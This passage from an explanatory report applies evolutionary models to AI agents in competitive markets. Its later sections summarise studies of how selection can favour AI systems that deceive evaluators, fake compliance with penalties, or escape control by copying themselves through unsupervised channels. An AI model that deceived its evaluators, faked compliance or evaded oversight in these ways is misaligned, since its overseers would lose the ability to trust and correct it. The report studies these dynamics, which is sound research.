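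AI may not be the main cause of low hiring. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* also points to higher interest rates and to firms cutting back after heavy hiring during the pandemic. White-collar employment was already falling in the months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have replaced staff with AI. If pandemic hiring is the cause, recruitment should recover once firms have shed the excess staff, whereas if agents are the cause, it should stay low, especially for tasks where agents are cheaper even after counting the costs of errors and supervision.

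*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found no effect on employment. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, and by 24.3% among service workers. This could be harm without displacement, if staff keep their work by becoming cheaper to employ. On the invented support desk, staff cost per routine call would have to fall from $4.00 to $1.40 to match the agent. The finding of no effect on employment may also be compatible with a fall in hiring, which takes years to change the total number of people in an occupation.

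Slower hiring could eventually weaken human-run strategies even where agents can't compete today. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* warns that young workers may lose the chance to gain experience as AI takes over routine entry-level tasks. If support staff learn to handle difficult calls by answering routine ones first, the retailer will have fewer experienced people in a few years and will pay more for them. If the staff's total cost per difficult call rose above $35, the agent could take over those calls without improving.

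## Following a trait through many successive versions

A customer-service agent that wins a market rarely keeps it for long in the same form. Its maker may release a faster version, or a rival a more careful one, and each successful release changes the market that the next one enters. Diekmann calls a series of such replacements a trait substitution sequence. To follow one, the analyst chooses a trait with a numerical scale and checks whether each successful invasion raises or lowers it.

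The trait in this section is the balance between speed and care. An agent at −2 is fast and cheap, one at 0 is a generalist, and one at +2 is slow and thorough.

### The selection gradient and the points where it vanishes

As before, s(y, x) is the invasion fitness of a newcomer with trait y when the resident has trait x. The selection gradient is the slope of that fitness at the resident's own trait value:

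G(x) = ∂s(y, x)/∂y, evaluated at y = x

Slightly more thorough versions can invade if G is positive, and slightly faster ones can if it is negative. A trait value x\* where G(x\*) = 0 is called a singular strategy.

Selection can lead to a singular strategy that is bad for the population. Brännström and colleagues show this with migratory birds that compete for a fixed number of nesting territories. Birds that arrive early are more likely to get a territory, but they raise fewer chicks because the weather is still harsh. Suppose a bird's competitive ability falls by 5% for each day later it arrives, and breeding success follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 days around the best date. The gradient is zero 5 days before the best date (0.05 × 10² = 5). With these invented numbers, the population ends up about 12% smaller than if every bird arrived on the best date. If the first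 agent to answer an enquiry usually gets the sale, selection could similarly favour agents that answer too soon to be accurate.

A singular strategy has two separate kinds of stability. It is convergence stable if small successive changes lead towards it from both sides, which requires the gradient to be positive below it and negative above it:

dG/dx < 0 at x = x\*

It is evolutionarily stable if no nearby type can invade once it is resident. Fitness must then have a peak there, not a valley:

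∂²s/∂y² < 0 at y = x = x\*

| Convergence stable? | Evolutionarily stable? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Versions approach the strategy and stay there |
| Yes | No | Versions approach it, then split into two diverging types |
| No | Yes | The strategy resists invasion, but a population that starts nearby moves away |
| No | No | Versions move away, though a large change may still produce two coexisting types |

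The split in the second row is called evolutionary branching. Biologists call the third case a "Garden of Eden" because a population can start there but can't reach it by small steps.

### When a generalist gives way to specialists

A standard model of competition shows how branching happens. Doebeli and Ispolatov (2018), in *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points*, use it with two curves. The first, K(x), is the number of contracts that type x would hold if it had the market to itself. The second, α, is how strongly two agents compete, which depends on the difference between their traits. A rare newcomer's fitness is:

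s(y, x) = r × [1 − α(y − x) × K(x) ÷ K(y)]

Here r is the maximum growth rate. Suppose demand is a bell curve of width 2 that peaks at the generalist, and competition is a bell curve of width 1 that peaks where two agents are identical:

K(x) = K₀ × exp(−x²/8) and α(y − x) = exp(−(y − x)²/2)

The top of the competition curve is flat, so a tiny difference from the resident hardly reduces competition. Only demand then affects the gradient:

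G(x) = r × K′(x) ÷ K(x) = −r × x/4

The gradient is zero only at x = 0. It is positive for fast agents and negative for thorough ones, and its slope is −r/4, so the middle is convergence stable. Once the generalist is resident, a newcomer's fitness is:

s(y, 0) = r × [1 − exp(−y²/2 + y²/8)] = r × [1 − exp(−3y²/8)]

This is positive for every y except zero, so the generalist is at a fitness minimum and any different type can invade. The second derivative at zero is also positive, at r × (1/1² − 1/2²) = 0.75r, which confirms the minimum. A specialist one unit away has a fitness of about 0.31r. Alone in the market, it could hold only 88% as many contracts as the generalist, but generalists compete with it only 61% as strongly as they compete with each other.

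If the competition curve has a width of 3 instead, the same specialist faces 95% of the competition. Its fitness becomes:

s(1, 0) = r × [1 − exp(−1/18 + 1/8)] ≈ −0.07r

The generalist now resists invasion, and no branching occurs. In this model, the middle is a branching point exactly when the competition curve is narrower than the demand curve.

After branching, the two types move apart until further differences would cost more demand than they save in competition. Doebeli and Ispolatov's formula puts them at:

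±(σ_α ÷ √2) × √ln(2σ_K² ÷ σ_α² − 1)

With a competition width σ_α of 1 and a demand width σ_K of 2, the specialists settle at about −0.99 and +0.99. Each holds about 77% as many contracts as the lone generalist did, so the whole market is 55% larger.

Other types can still invade this pair. With the two specialists as residents, the model gives a new generalist a fitness of about 0.05r and an extremely thorough agent at +2 a fitness of about 0.22r. The market could therefore come to support several types, including the kind of generalist that the specialists replaced.

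Doebeli and Ispolatov also found cases, using curves with flatter tops, where a population in the middle resists every rare newcomer but can still split if two new types, one on each side, together reach a threshold share. With demand of width 1 and competition of width 1.2, the two types then diverge and settle as a stable pair. A market that has settled on a generalist could therefore split after two large launches, even if small launches had always failed.

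To apply the model, the analyst has to estimate the width of demand from the contracts that agents of different speeds win, and the width of competition from how much business an agent loses to rivals of similar and different speeds. Software that sends each call to the most suitable agent would narrow the competition curve and favour specialists. If retailers insist on a single supplier for every call, a fast agent and a thorough one compete for the same contract, which favours the generalist.

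The model assumes that an agent has one position on the scale. An agent that answers easy calls quickly and takes longer over difficult ones could serve both ends of the market. Specialists would then survive only if this flexibility made the agent more expensive or worse at each kind of call.

### Reading a pairwise invasibility plot

A pairwise invasibility plot shows which newcomers can invade which residents. The resident's trait is on the horizontal axis and the newcomer's is on the vertical axis. The table is a coarse version of this plot for the competition width of 3. A "+" means the newcomer can invade, a "−" means it can't, and a "0" means the two types are identical.

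| Newcomer's trait | Resident at −2 | Resident at −1 | Resident at 0 | Resident at 1 | Resident at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | + | + | − | − | 0 |
| 1 | + | + | − | 0 | + |
| 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| −1 | + | 0 | − | + | + |
| −2 | 0 | − | − | + | + |

Suppose the resident is at −2 and the next release is at −1. The cell for this pair contains a plus, so the newcomer invades. If it replaces the resident, the analyst moves to the column for −1, where a release at 0 can invade. The column for 0 contains no plus, so the sequence ends there. Diekmann compares this to climbing stairs, with a vertical step for each new version and a horizontal step back to the diagonal when that version becomes the resident.

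With a competition width of 1, every cell in the middle column except the zero would be a plus. Small steps would still lead towards the middle. For example, slightly more thorough versions can invade a resident at −1, but faster ones can't unless they lie beyond about −1.67.

The plot also shows which pairs can coexist. In the table, agents at −1 and 1 can each invade the other, so the pair passes the two-way test and may share a market for years. But a later release at 0 can invade the pair, and neither of them can invade it once it is resident, so both may lose the market to it. Diekmann therefore advises checking whether a coexisting pair is converging or diverging.

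### How fast the trait changes

The plot shows direction but not speed. For speed, biologists use the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics:

dx/dt = ½ × μ × v × n(x) × G(x)

- μ is the chance that a new copy carries a change in the trait.
- v is the variance of those changes, a measure of their typical size squared.
- n(x) is the number of resident copies, since more copies give more chances for a change.
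- G(x) is the selection gradient, which sets the direction and strength of selection.
- The factor of ½ is there because about half of all changes go in the wrong direction and fail.

If the typical change doubles in size, v quadruples and so does the speed of evolution, because a larger step moves the trait further and its larger advantage makes the new version more likely to survive its first few users. In the competition model, the gradient shrinks as the trait approaches the middle, so progress slows. Bovier and Kraut point out that a population following the equation does not reach a singular strategy in finite time. Real populations change in separate steps, so they can land on either side of it, which is how branching begins.

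### When every step succeeds and the population collapses

A series of successful invasions can make conditions steadily worse for the types involved. Diekmann shows that this always happens when a single number, such as the amount of food, describes the environment and each successful newcomer replaces the resident. The newcomer wins because it can survive on less food, and it then leaves less food behind. If agents competed only on price, each replacement would lower the price, which would help retailers but shrink the makers' margins.

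The population may shrink gradually. In Diekmann's simple model of cannibalism, a more cannibalistic type always invades, because it gains food while everyone shares the risk of being eaten. The population halves each time cannibalism doubles, so it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Evolutionary suicide is more abrupt. In a model that Kalle Parvinen devised and Diekmann describes, consumers eat a living resource that dies out if it becomes too scarce. Consumers that find food faster always replace slower ones. The population is steady at first, but then begins to swing between abundance and scarcity. The swings grow until one more successful invasion pushes the resource below the level it needs to survive, and both die out.

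*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes another case, in soil microbes that release enzymes to break down dead matter. All the microbes nearby share the food, but only the producers use up resources making the enzymes. In a large, isolated population, selection always favours microbes that make less enzyme, until the population starves. In smaller populations, the producers sometimes take over by chance. Although evolutionary suicide occurs in many ecological models, *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that few researchers have looked for it in real populations.

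Agents could follow the same path. In a hypothetical example, shoppers use agents to file refund claims, and retailers pay these claims without checking them as long as the average is no more than four a month per shopper. An agent that files more claims wins more refunds, so shoppers switch to it. Versions that file two, three and then four claims each replace the version before. A version that files five also invades easily, because it barely raises the average while it is rare. Once it spreads and pushes the average above four, retailers stop accepting claims from agents, and all the agents lose their business, including any that still file only one.

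Invasion fitness was positive at every step, so it gave no warning that the market might be unable to support a new version. To check for this, the analyst has to calculate what the market would look like with each new version as the resident.

### Small, rare and undirected changes

The canonical equation assumes that changes are small and rare and have no preferred direction. None of these assumptions fits AI development well, though they fit some cases better than others.

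A major release can jump past a singular strategy instead of approaching it. Changes can also be too small for the theory to apply. Bovier and Kraut's proof requires steps large enough for their effect to stand out from chance fluctuations in the resident's numbers, which are typically about 1% in a population of 10,000.

Changes must also be rare enough for one takeover to finish before the next successful version appears. The usual mathematical condition is that μ is much smaller than 1 ÷ (n × ln n). For 10,000 one-year contracts, this means far fewer than one new version every nine years, but AI companies release new models much more often.

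Some replacements finish before the next version appears. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost most of its share of Anthropic's users within a month of the next release, so it is reasonable to treat one company's versions as a sequence of separate replacements. Competition between companies is slower. At the average rate at which Anthropic gained on OpenAI in business spending from 2023 to 2025, a supplier would take about ten years to go from 1% to 99% of the two companies' combined share, and many new models would appear in that time. Bovier and Kraut quote Hans Metz, a founder of the field, as writing that the assumption that each replacement finishes before the next variant appears "holds good only rather rarely" in reality, but that careful use of it can still give fair approximations.

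Developers also choose the direction of change. Laufer and colleagues tested this by arranging the 20 most common licences on Hugging Face in a single order. When a model's licence differed from its parent's, the change followed that order 84% of the time. The figure was 95% for changes in a model's task. Random changes would have followed such an order only about half the time.

Experimental systems that rewrite themselves also make directed changes. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores and few children, and each parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs before proposing a new feature.

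An equation published by George Price, Maynard Smith's co-author, separates selection from directed change:

Change in the average trait = effect of selection + average change between parent and offspring

Suppose higher trait values mean more thorough agents and lower values mean faster ones. Half of all agents are at 0 and leave 1.0 copies each, and the other half are at +1 and leave 1.2 each. Selection raises the share at +1 to 54.5%, which increases the average trait by 0.045. If developers also make every new copy 0.1 faster than its parent, the average falls by 0.055 overall. Agents become faster even though selection favours thoroughness, so an analyst who inferred the selection gradient from this trend would get the wrong sign.

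### Harris's theory of AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from Price's equation. It models a future in which AI systems design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each design receives. This allocation is the design's fitness, because it determines how many descendants the design can have.

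In biology, a mutation is usually small and a later mutation can reverse it. Harris instead models an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program produces certain successors with fixed probabilities, and a lineage never returns to an earlier program. People control the fitness of each program but not which successors it designs.

#### Why fitness need not rise

In this model, a design's success depends on its lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation. The average is geometric because growth compounds. Suppose design A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while design B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After ten generations, A's lineage has grown threefold and B's 512-fold. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2.

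A descendant's lineage exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. When all these exponents exist, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share, however successful it looks at first.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a similar mismatch in real coding agents, where a high benchmark score doesn't reliably indicate which agents will produce the best successors. It therefore proposes a measure that combines the scores of an agent's descendants.

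Average fitness can fall when systems design their own successors. If every program can design only one successor and each successor is worse than the last, fitness falls towards zero because there is no better program to select. In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher showed that average fitness rises when each type has a fixed fitness and offspring copy their parents exactly, but self-designing systems produce altered offspring.

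Even in biology, the fittest type doesn't always win. Harris gives a formula for the growth of populations that mutate around a fitness peak. Applied to ten traits and a mutation variance one-tenth of the squared width of the peak, it gives a growth rate of only 21% of the maximum. For a peak half as high but ten times as wide, it gives about 43% of that maximum, so the population on the lower peak wins. Similarly, an agent that performs slightly worse but still works after retailers edit its instructions could spread further than a better agent that stops working after such edits.

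#### The locking condition

Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and makes only locked copies.

Suppose the limit is 10 and η is 10%. The proof compares everything with a threshold just below the limit, such as 9.5:

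1. Some reachable program has a fitness above 9.5, and its locked copies multiply by more than 9.5 in every generation.
2. Programs with a fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5.
3. Unlocked programs above 9.5 turn at least a tenth of their offspring into locked copies, so their remaining offspring multiply by at most 0.9 × 10 = 9.
4. The locked programs above 9.5 therefore outgrow everything else.

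The same argument works for any threshold closer to 10. Locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so nearly all the systems have stopped redesigning themselves.

Under a weaker condition, that each program has a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can keep rising and falling. The condition guarantees only that the geometric average of fitness eventually stays at or above η times the limit, which is 1 in this example. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of very unfit programs can keep appearing even with locking.

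High fitness also doesn't guarantee usefulness to people. If average usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, then as programs near maximum fitness it approaches the value expected there, which may be low. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected result can be disastrous even when almost every program is near maximum fitness.

#### Capability and deception

Harris then supposes that people allocate computing power partly by their own judgment, which a program can manipulate. Fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving evaluators. A program can have any combination of the two, and its successors inherit them independently. Under locking and limited fitness, the population approaches the maximum of both capability and deception.

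Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a design's fitness and deception up to 2. A fully capable but honest design has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable design with maximum deception has 12. The ratio of deceptive to honest designs therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, or about 38 over 20 generations. Penalties for the deception that evaluators detect don't prevent this if some undetected form still raises fitness, because selection then favours that form.

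The result depends on deception adding to fitness without reducing capability. If every deceptive strategy lowered total fitness, selection would favour honesty under the same mathematics. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective performance on a well-defined task instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the task, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators.

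Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out communication and strategy between AI systems, responses to human behaviour, and designs that combine code from several ancestors. It also gives each program a fixed fitness, whatever else is in the population. In the competition model, fitness changes with the residents, but steps are assumed to be small and undirected. An analyst studying self-designing agents in a competitive market would need a model in which fitness depends on the population and steps can be large and directed, because a design that succeeds alone may fail once its descendants have filled the market.

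## Models of when selection favours less aligned agents

A less aligned variant is a type that does less to benefit its users or the public than a competing type. Suppose every customer-service agent spends 10% of its revenue looking for fraud and warning all retailers about it. A new agent is identical except that it spends this money on winning contracts. It still receives the other agents' warnings, so its customers are just as safe. If the new agent's contracts double each year while the resident agents' contracts grow by a factor of 1.8, its invasion fitness is ln(2.0 ÷ 1.8), or about 0.11 a year.

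This calculation leaves out the value of the warnings because they help both types equally. The newcomer can therefore displace the residents, after which nobody sends warnings and every retailer loses more to fraud. Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI rests partly on costs of this kind. The problem doesn't arise when the buyer notices an agent's care and pays for it, because the care then helps that type of agent spread.

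An aligned type with such a disadvantage can resist invasion only if it gets some benefit that its rivals don't. People can reward aligned agents directly, or buyers can choose agents by reputation. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can stop cooperating with those that betray them. Groups can also refuse to deal with defectors at all.

### Rewards, reputation and exclusion

Lo and Zhao derive a simple condition for rewards to be enough. Suppose people reward an aligned agent with probability s and mistakenly reward a self-serving one with probability 1 − s. Let B be the reward and c the cost of alignment, both as shares of what the agent would otherwise earn. Full alignment spreads if:

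(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

This condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping evolves if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. If alignment costs 10% and people are right 90% of the time, the reward must be at least 12.5%. If they are right only 60% of the time, the reward must be at least 50%.

Market prices could provide such a reward through reputation. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which machines produce both consumer goods and copies of themselves. An efficient machine makes one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to consumers. If buyers can read each machine's program, machines that make extra copies sell for nothing. Firms then run them less, so they don't spread.

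The result changes if buyers see only a noisy record of how many copies a machine's parent made. Suppose the record can be wrong by up to 0.10 copies in either direction, and large errors are rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then has a record too high for an efficient machine only 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers scrap all its offspring in those cases, it leaves 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies on average, so it spreads. A machine that makes 1.05 copies exceeds the limit 12.5% of the time and would leave only 0.92. (These figures apply Ely and Szentes's formula to an invented pattern of errors.)

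Ely and Szentes prove that small deviations can invade if the record is even slightly inaccurate. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that buyers trust any record an efficient machine could have produced. Buyers could deter small deviations too by paying a little less for every suspiciously high record, but they have little reason to do so while nearly all machines are efficient.

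Repeated interaction often protected cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, but in one model of a race between AI developers, the threat of retaliation keeps developers safe only when unsafe work is also very risky for the winner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses this race, in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work in every round. Unsafe work brings faster progress but raises the chance that the winner suffers a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the most common strategy at three levels of maximum risk. At 10%, developers always choose unsafe work. At 60%, they start unsafe and then copy their rival, so two such developers stay unsafe throughout. At 90%, they start safe and then copy their rival.

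#### Groups that exclude defectors

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies exclusion in an economy of AI farmers. The farmers grow hops or barley, trade with each other to make beer, and split the beer between giving it to humans and expanding their own farms. A farmer that gives beer to humans expands more slowly.

Altruists share their beer and trade with anyone, so they lose to selfish farmers, which keep everything. Enforcers share and trade only with others that share, which keeps selfish farmers out at first. But farmers that share without checking their partners do just as well as enforcers, so they can spread by chance, as Mice could among Retaliators. Selfish farmers can then exploit them.

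Norm enforcers close this gap by also rejecting partners with different trading rules. Rare mutants can then trade only with each other, so they die out. However, if norm enforcers give half their beer to humans, selfish farmers take over once they exceed a third of the population, while norm enforcers need two-thirds to regain control. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, Chassang's formula implies that norm enforcers dominate a population of ten only about 0.2% of the time.

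Pragmatic norm enforcers avoid this disadvantage by behaving like selfish farmers unless they form a large majority, in which case they share and exclude others. Under suitable conditions, when mutations are very rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish farmers is entirely pragmatic at least half the time.

Chassang then had OpenAI's gpt-6-luna run 100 farms for 100 rounds, repeating each condition ten times. The pragmatic farmers followed milder rules than in the theory, still giving 30% to humans when their partner didn't share.

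| Starting rules | Share of beer given to humans | Units of beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave a larger share than enforcers but hardly more beer, because they refused so many trades. Sharing declined over time in every condition, and in the first three it averaged about 6% over the last 20 rounds. Selection may not explain the whole decline, because the language model also revised each farm's rules after every round based on that farm's results. The rules could therefore have drifted towards growth even if all the farms had expanded equally.

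### Alignment as insurance against shared failures

Alignment can also survive without regular rewards if it helps a type recover from disasters. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with copies of an agent that must each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only the copies that completed the task reproduce, and in the rest, only those that followed the rule do.

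A type whose copies always complete the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule instead. Because growth compounds, the type that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

Lo and Zhao apply this principle to AI systems that depend on people for repairs. In their model, a lineage is a family of AI copies that share a policy, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. A self-directed copy spends all its earnings on making more copies, while an aligned copy spends a share c of them on a service to people.

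Most generations are normal, but with probability p a shock, such as a failure of shared weights or infrastructure, hits every copy in the lineage at once. Copies then survive only if people or the lineage itself restore them. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target aligned copies. The table shows the average number of copies each copy leaves.

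| | In a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned copy | s × H + A | m × (1 − c) |
| Self-directed copy | (1 − s) × H + A | m |

Human restoration capacity, H, is the number of copies that people's help adds for each copy they choose to restore. Autonomous restoration capacity, A, is the number of copies each copy leaves after a shock without human help. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves m copies.

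Each lineage has a fixed share f of copies that take the aligned action. Its long-run growth rate is:

p × ln(average copies left in a shock) + (1 − p) × ln(average copies left in a normal generation)

The growth-optimal aligned share is the value of f that makes this rate as high as possible:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)

The share is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives a number above one. Lo and Zhao call the three terms the hedge, leakage and substitution.

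- The hedge is the value of alignment as insurance. It increases when shocks are more common and decreases when alignment costs more.
- Leakage is the help that people give to self-directed copies by mistake. These copies get some of the protection without paying for it.
- Substitution is the protection that a lineage provides for itself, which makes human help less valuable.

#### A worked case

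The table shows the growth-optimal share at different levels of targeting accuracy and autonomous capacity when the probability of a shock is 0.02, alignment reduces earnings by 10%, and people offer no rewards in normal generations.

| Targeting accuracy | Autonomous capacity as a share of human capacity | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
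| 90% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 85.5% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.204 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Selection eliminates alignment if accuracy is about 86% or lower, or if autonomous capacity reaches about 20% of human capacity. The two effects add up, so at 90% accuracy, autonomous capacity needs to reach only 6% of human capacity.

Even in the best mixture, four-fifths of the copies are self-directed. A lineage with more aligned copies would recover better from shocks, but it would lose too much growth in the 98% of generations without a shock. A fully self-directed lineage would die out at the first shock, which arrives after 50 generations on average. There is a 36% chance of no shock in 50 generations, in which case the self-directed lineage would have grown 2.7 times as much as the best mixture. An analyst with only a few years of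 usage records could easily conclude that the self-directed lineage was winning.

Selection for alignment can also be very slow. At 90% accuracy, the best mixture's growth rate exceeds that of a fully self-directed lineage by only about 0.2% a generation. If the mixture began at a tenth of its rival's size, it would need at least 1,100 generations on average to catch up, according to Lo and Zhao's formula. That is about 280 years, even if each generation lasts three months.

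### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage could invest in its own repairs instead of earning help from people. If targeting is perfect and human restoration capacity is 1, each unit of earnings spent on alignment brings ten units of restoration after a shock (1 ÷ 0.10). If a unit spent on backup systems brings more than ten, selection switches completely from alignment to self-reliance. In the worked case, the lineage gives up 2% of its earnings either way, but people no longer benefit.

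Human help can also become less valuable as the number of AI copies grows. Suppose a lineage's own capacity is 2% of human capacity, which gives an aligned share of 0.18. If the number of copies grows tenfold and people can't restore any more than before, the lineage's own capacity rises to 20% of the human help available per copy, and the aligned share falls almost to zero. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. If it can't, shocks may shrink the population enough for alignment to return. The number of copies matters less for software repairs, because one patch can restore every copy that needs it.

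Accurate targeting has its own free-rider problem. A retailer that audits its agents pays for the audit, but if the audit makes agents more honest in general, all retailers benefit. Lo and Zhao model the problem as natural selection among people over many generations. In their model, if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who target their help are at a disadvantage and disappear.

Targeting can last if people who target their help also gain something extra, but only above a critical mass. In the worked example, at least 71% of people must target perfectly before selection favours any alignment, assuming the rest help at random. Firms that copy their most profitable competitors could face the same problem within a few years, because business practices spread faster than inherited behaviour.

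#### Enough alignment for people to survive

The amount of alignment that maximises AI growth may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects have no upper limit, human survival requires an aligned share greater than:

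harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Here harm is the effect of a unit of self-directed activity, and benefit is the effect of a unit of aligned activity. If they are equal, more than half of AI activity must be aligned for total benefit to exceed total harm. In the worked case, at most 20% of activity is aligned, so the benefit per unit would have to be more than four times the harm. At 90% accuracy, it would have to be about twelve times.

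If alignment is below the required level and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population in the model shrinks to zero. The decline can reinforce itself, because fewer people can carry out fewer repairs, which gives AI less reason to help them. Human growth can reinforce alignment in the same way. In 52% of 1,000 simulations that started from the same point and differed only in their shocks, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations. AI that can't restore itself at all doesn't drive people to extinction in this model, because it declines with them.

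### Penalties, faking and escape

People can also restrict the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four responses to this restriction. A system can remain self-directed, comply, fake compliance, or escape control by copying itself through channels people don't supervise.

In their example, compliance reduces growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escape by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the self-directed and compliant systems, while systems that fake or escape always avoid the penalty. The table shows each type's growth relative to that of an unpenalised self-directed system.

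| Growth lost by systems judged self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping | Fastest-growing type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Faking |

Compliance grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Heavier penalties favour faking because evaluators sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake. Reducing the error rate to 5% would make compliance grow fastest at any penalty above about 11%. But if faking cost less than compliance, no penalty would make compliance grow fastest. Harris reached a similar conclusion about self-designing systems, where selection favours whatever deception evaluators fail to detect.

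Alignment that depends on penalties can fade once people stop imposing them. Suppose aligned agents leave 5% fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones, and people help all systems equally. After 50 generations without a penalty, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies would fall to about 8% of its initial value. Brennan and colleagues find a similar effect in agents that learn from experience. Training that rewards only task completion gradually undoes what an agent learned from people about conduct. More experience with people slows this reversal, but less so if the agent has limited memory.

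People also need to be able to manage without AI to restrict it. Lo and Zhao assume that the strongest penalty people can impose is proportional to the share who keep this ability. If AI systems fail in 10% of human generations and keeping the ability reduces human reproduction by 30%, selection favours a share of one-third (0.10 ÷ 0.30). More reliable AI would reduce this share and therefore weaken human control.

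### Selection by imperfect tests

Developers choose which models to release and build on partly by testing them. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studies what happens when these tests are imperfect. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one score for how much it helps the model pass an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. A deceptive belief helps the model pass but is harmful. Models that do better on the test are more likely to become parents of the next generation.

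Suppose both scores follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ between them. Before selection begins, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

The expected share of beliefs that are harmful but pass the test is 25% if the test is unrelated to true value, 17% at a correlation of 0.5 and 10% at 0.8. It falls to zero only at a perfect correlation. Selection can then raise the share by removing beliefs that fail the test, whether or not they are harmful. In simulations with no correlation, it rose from the expected 25% to about 35%.

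In a second setting, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. This increase overstates the effect of selection because the clusters overlap, and the 10% leaves out some beliefs from the other two that also count as deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 50%, the final share was 55%.

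Eicher also allowed mutation, which randomly replaced some of a model's beliefs, much as further training might. With a fixed test and strong selection, mutation raised test performance by 38% but didn't raise the models' true value. On its own, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Improving the evaluators, so that test scores followed true value more closely over time, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test performance.

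The best results came from combining mutation, updated tests and improving evaluators. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 percentage points and true value rose, while test performance stayed about the same. Eicher argues that mutation supplied new beliefs and the improving tests selected the better ones. The study didn't test the measures in pairs, so two of them might have worked as well as all three.

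### Which assumptions matter

The models differ in who rewards alignment and in what a less aligned type can do. The table lists an important assumption in each model and what could happen if that assumption fails.

| Model | Source of the advantage for alignment | Important assumption | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ely and Szentes | Market prices | Buyers trust any record that an efficient machine could have produced | Lower prices for suspicious records could keep out small deviations |
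| Chassang | Trade with other agents | Agents can read each other's rules | Selfish agents could pose as enforcers |
| Lo and Zhao | Restoration by people | Copies in a lineage choose their actions independently | Selection would favour full alignment or none |
| Eicher | Test results | Harmful beliefs affect copying only through the test | Users could abandon harmful models that passed |

Lo and Zhao's thresholds depend heavily on copies choosing their actions independently. If all copies took the same action in each generation, a lineage couldn't spread its risk between two kinds of behaviour. In the worked case, selection would then favour alignment only if targeting accuracy exceeded 99.4%, instead of about 86%. Even with perfect targeting, an autonomous capacity of about 0.6% of human capacity, instead of 20%, would be enough to eliminate selection for alignment. Copies with the same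 weights and instructions may often act alike, so the stricter thresholds could be more realistic.

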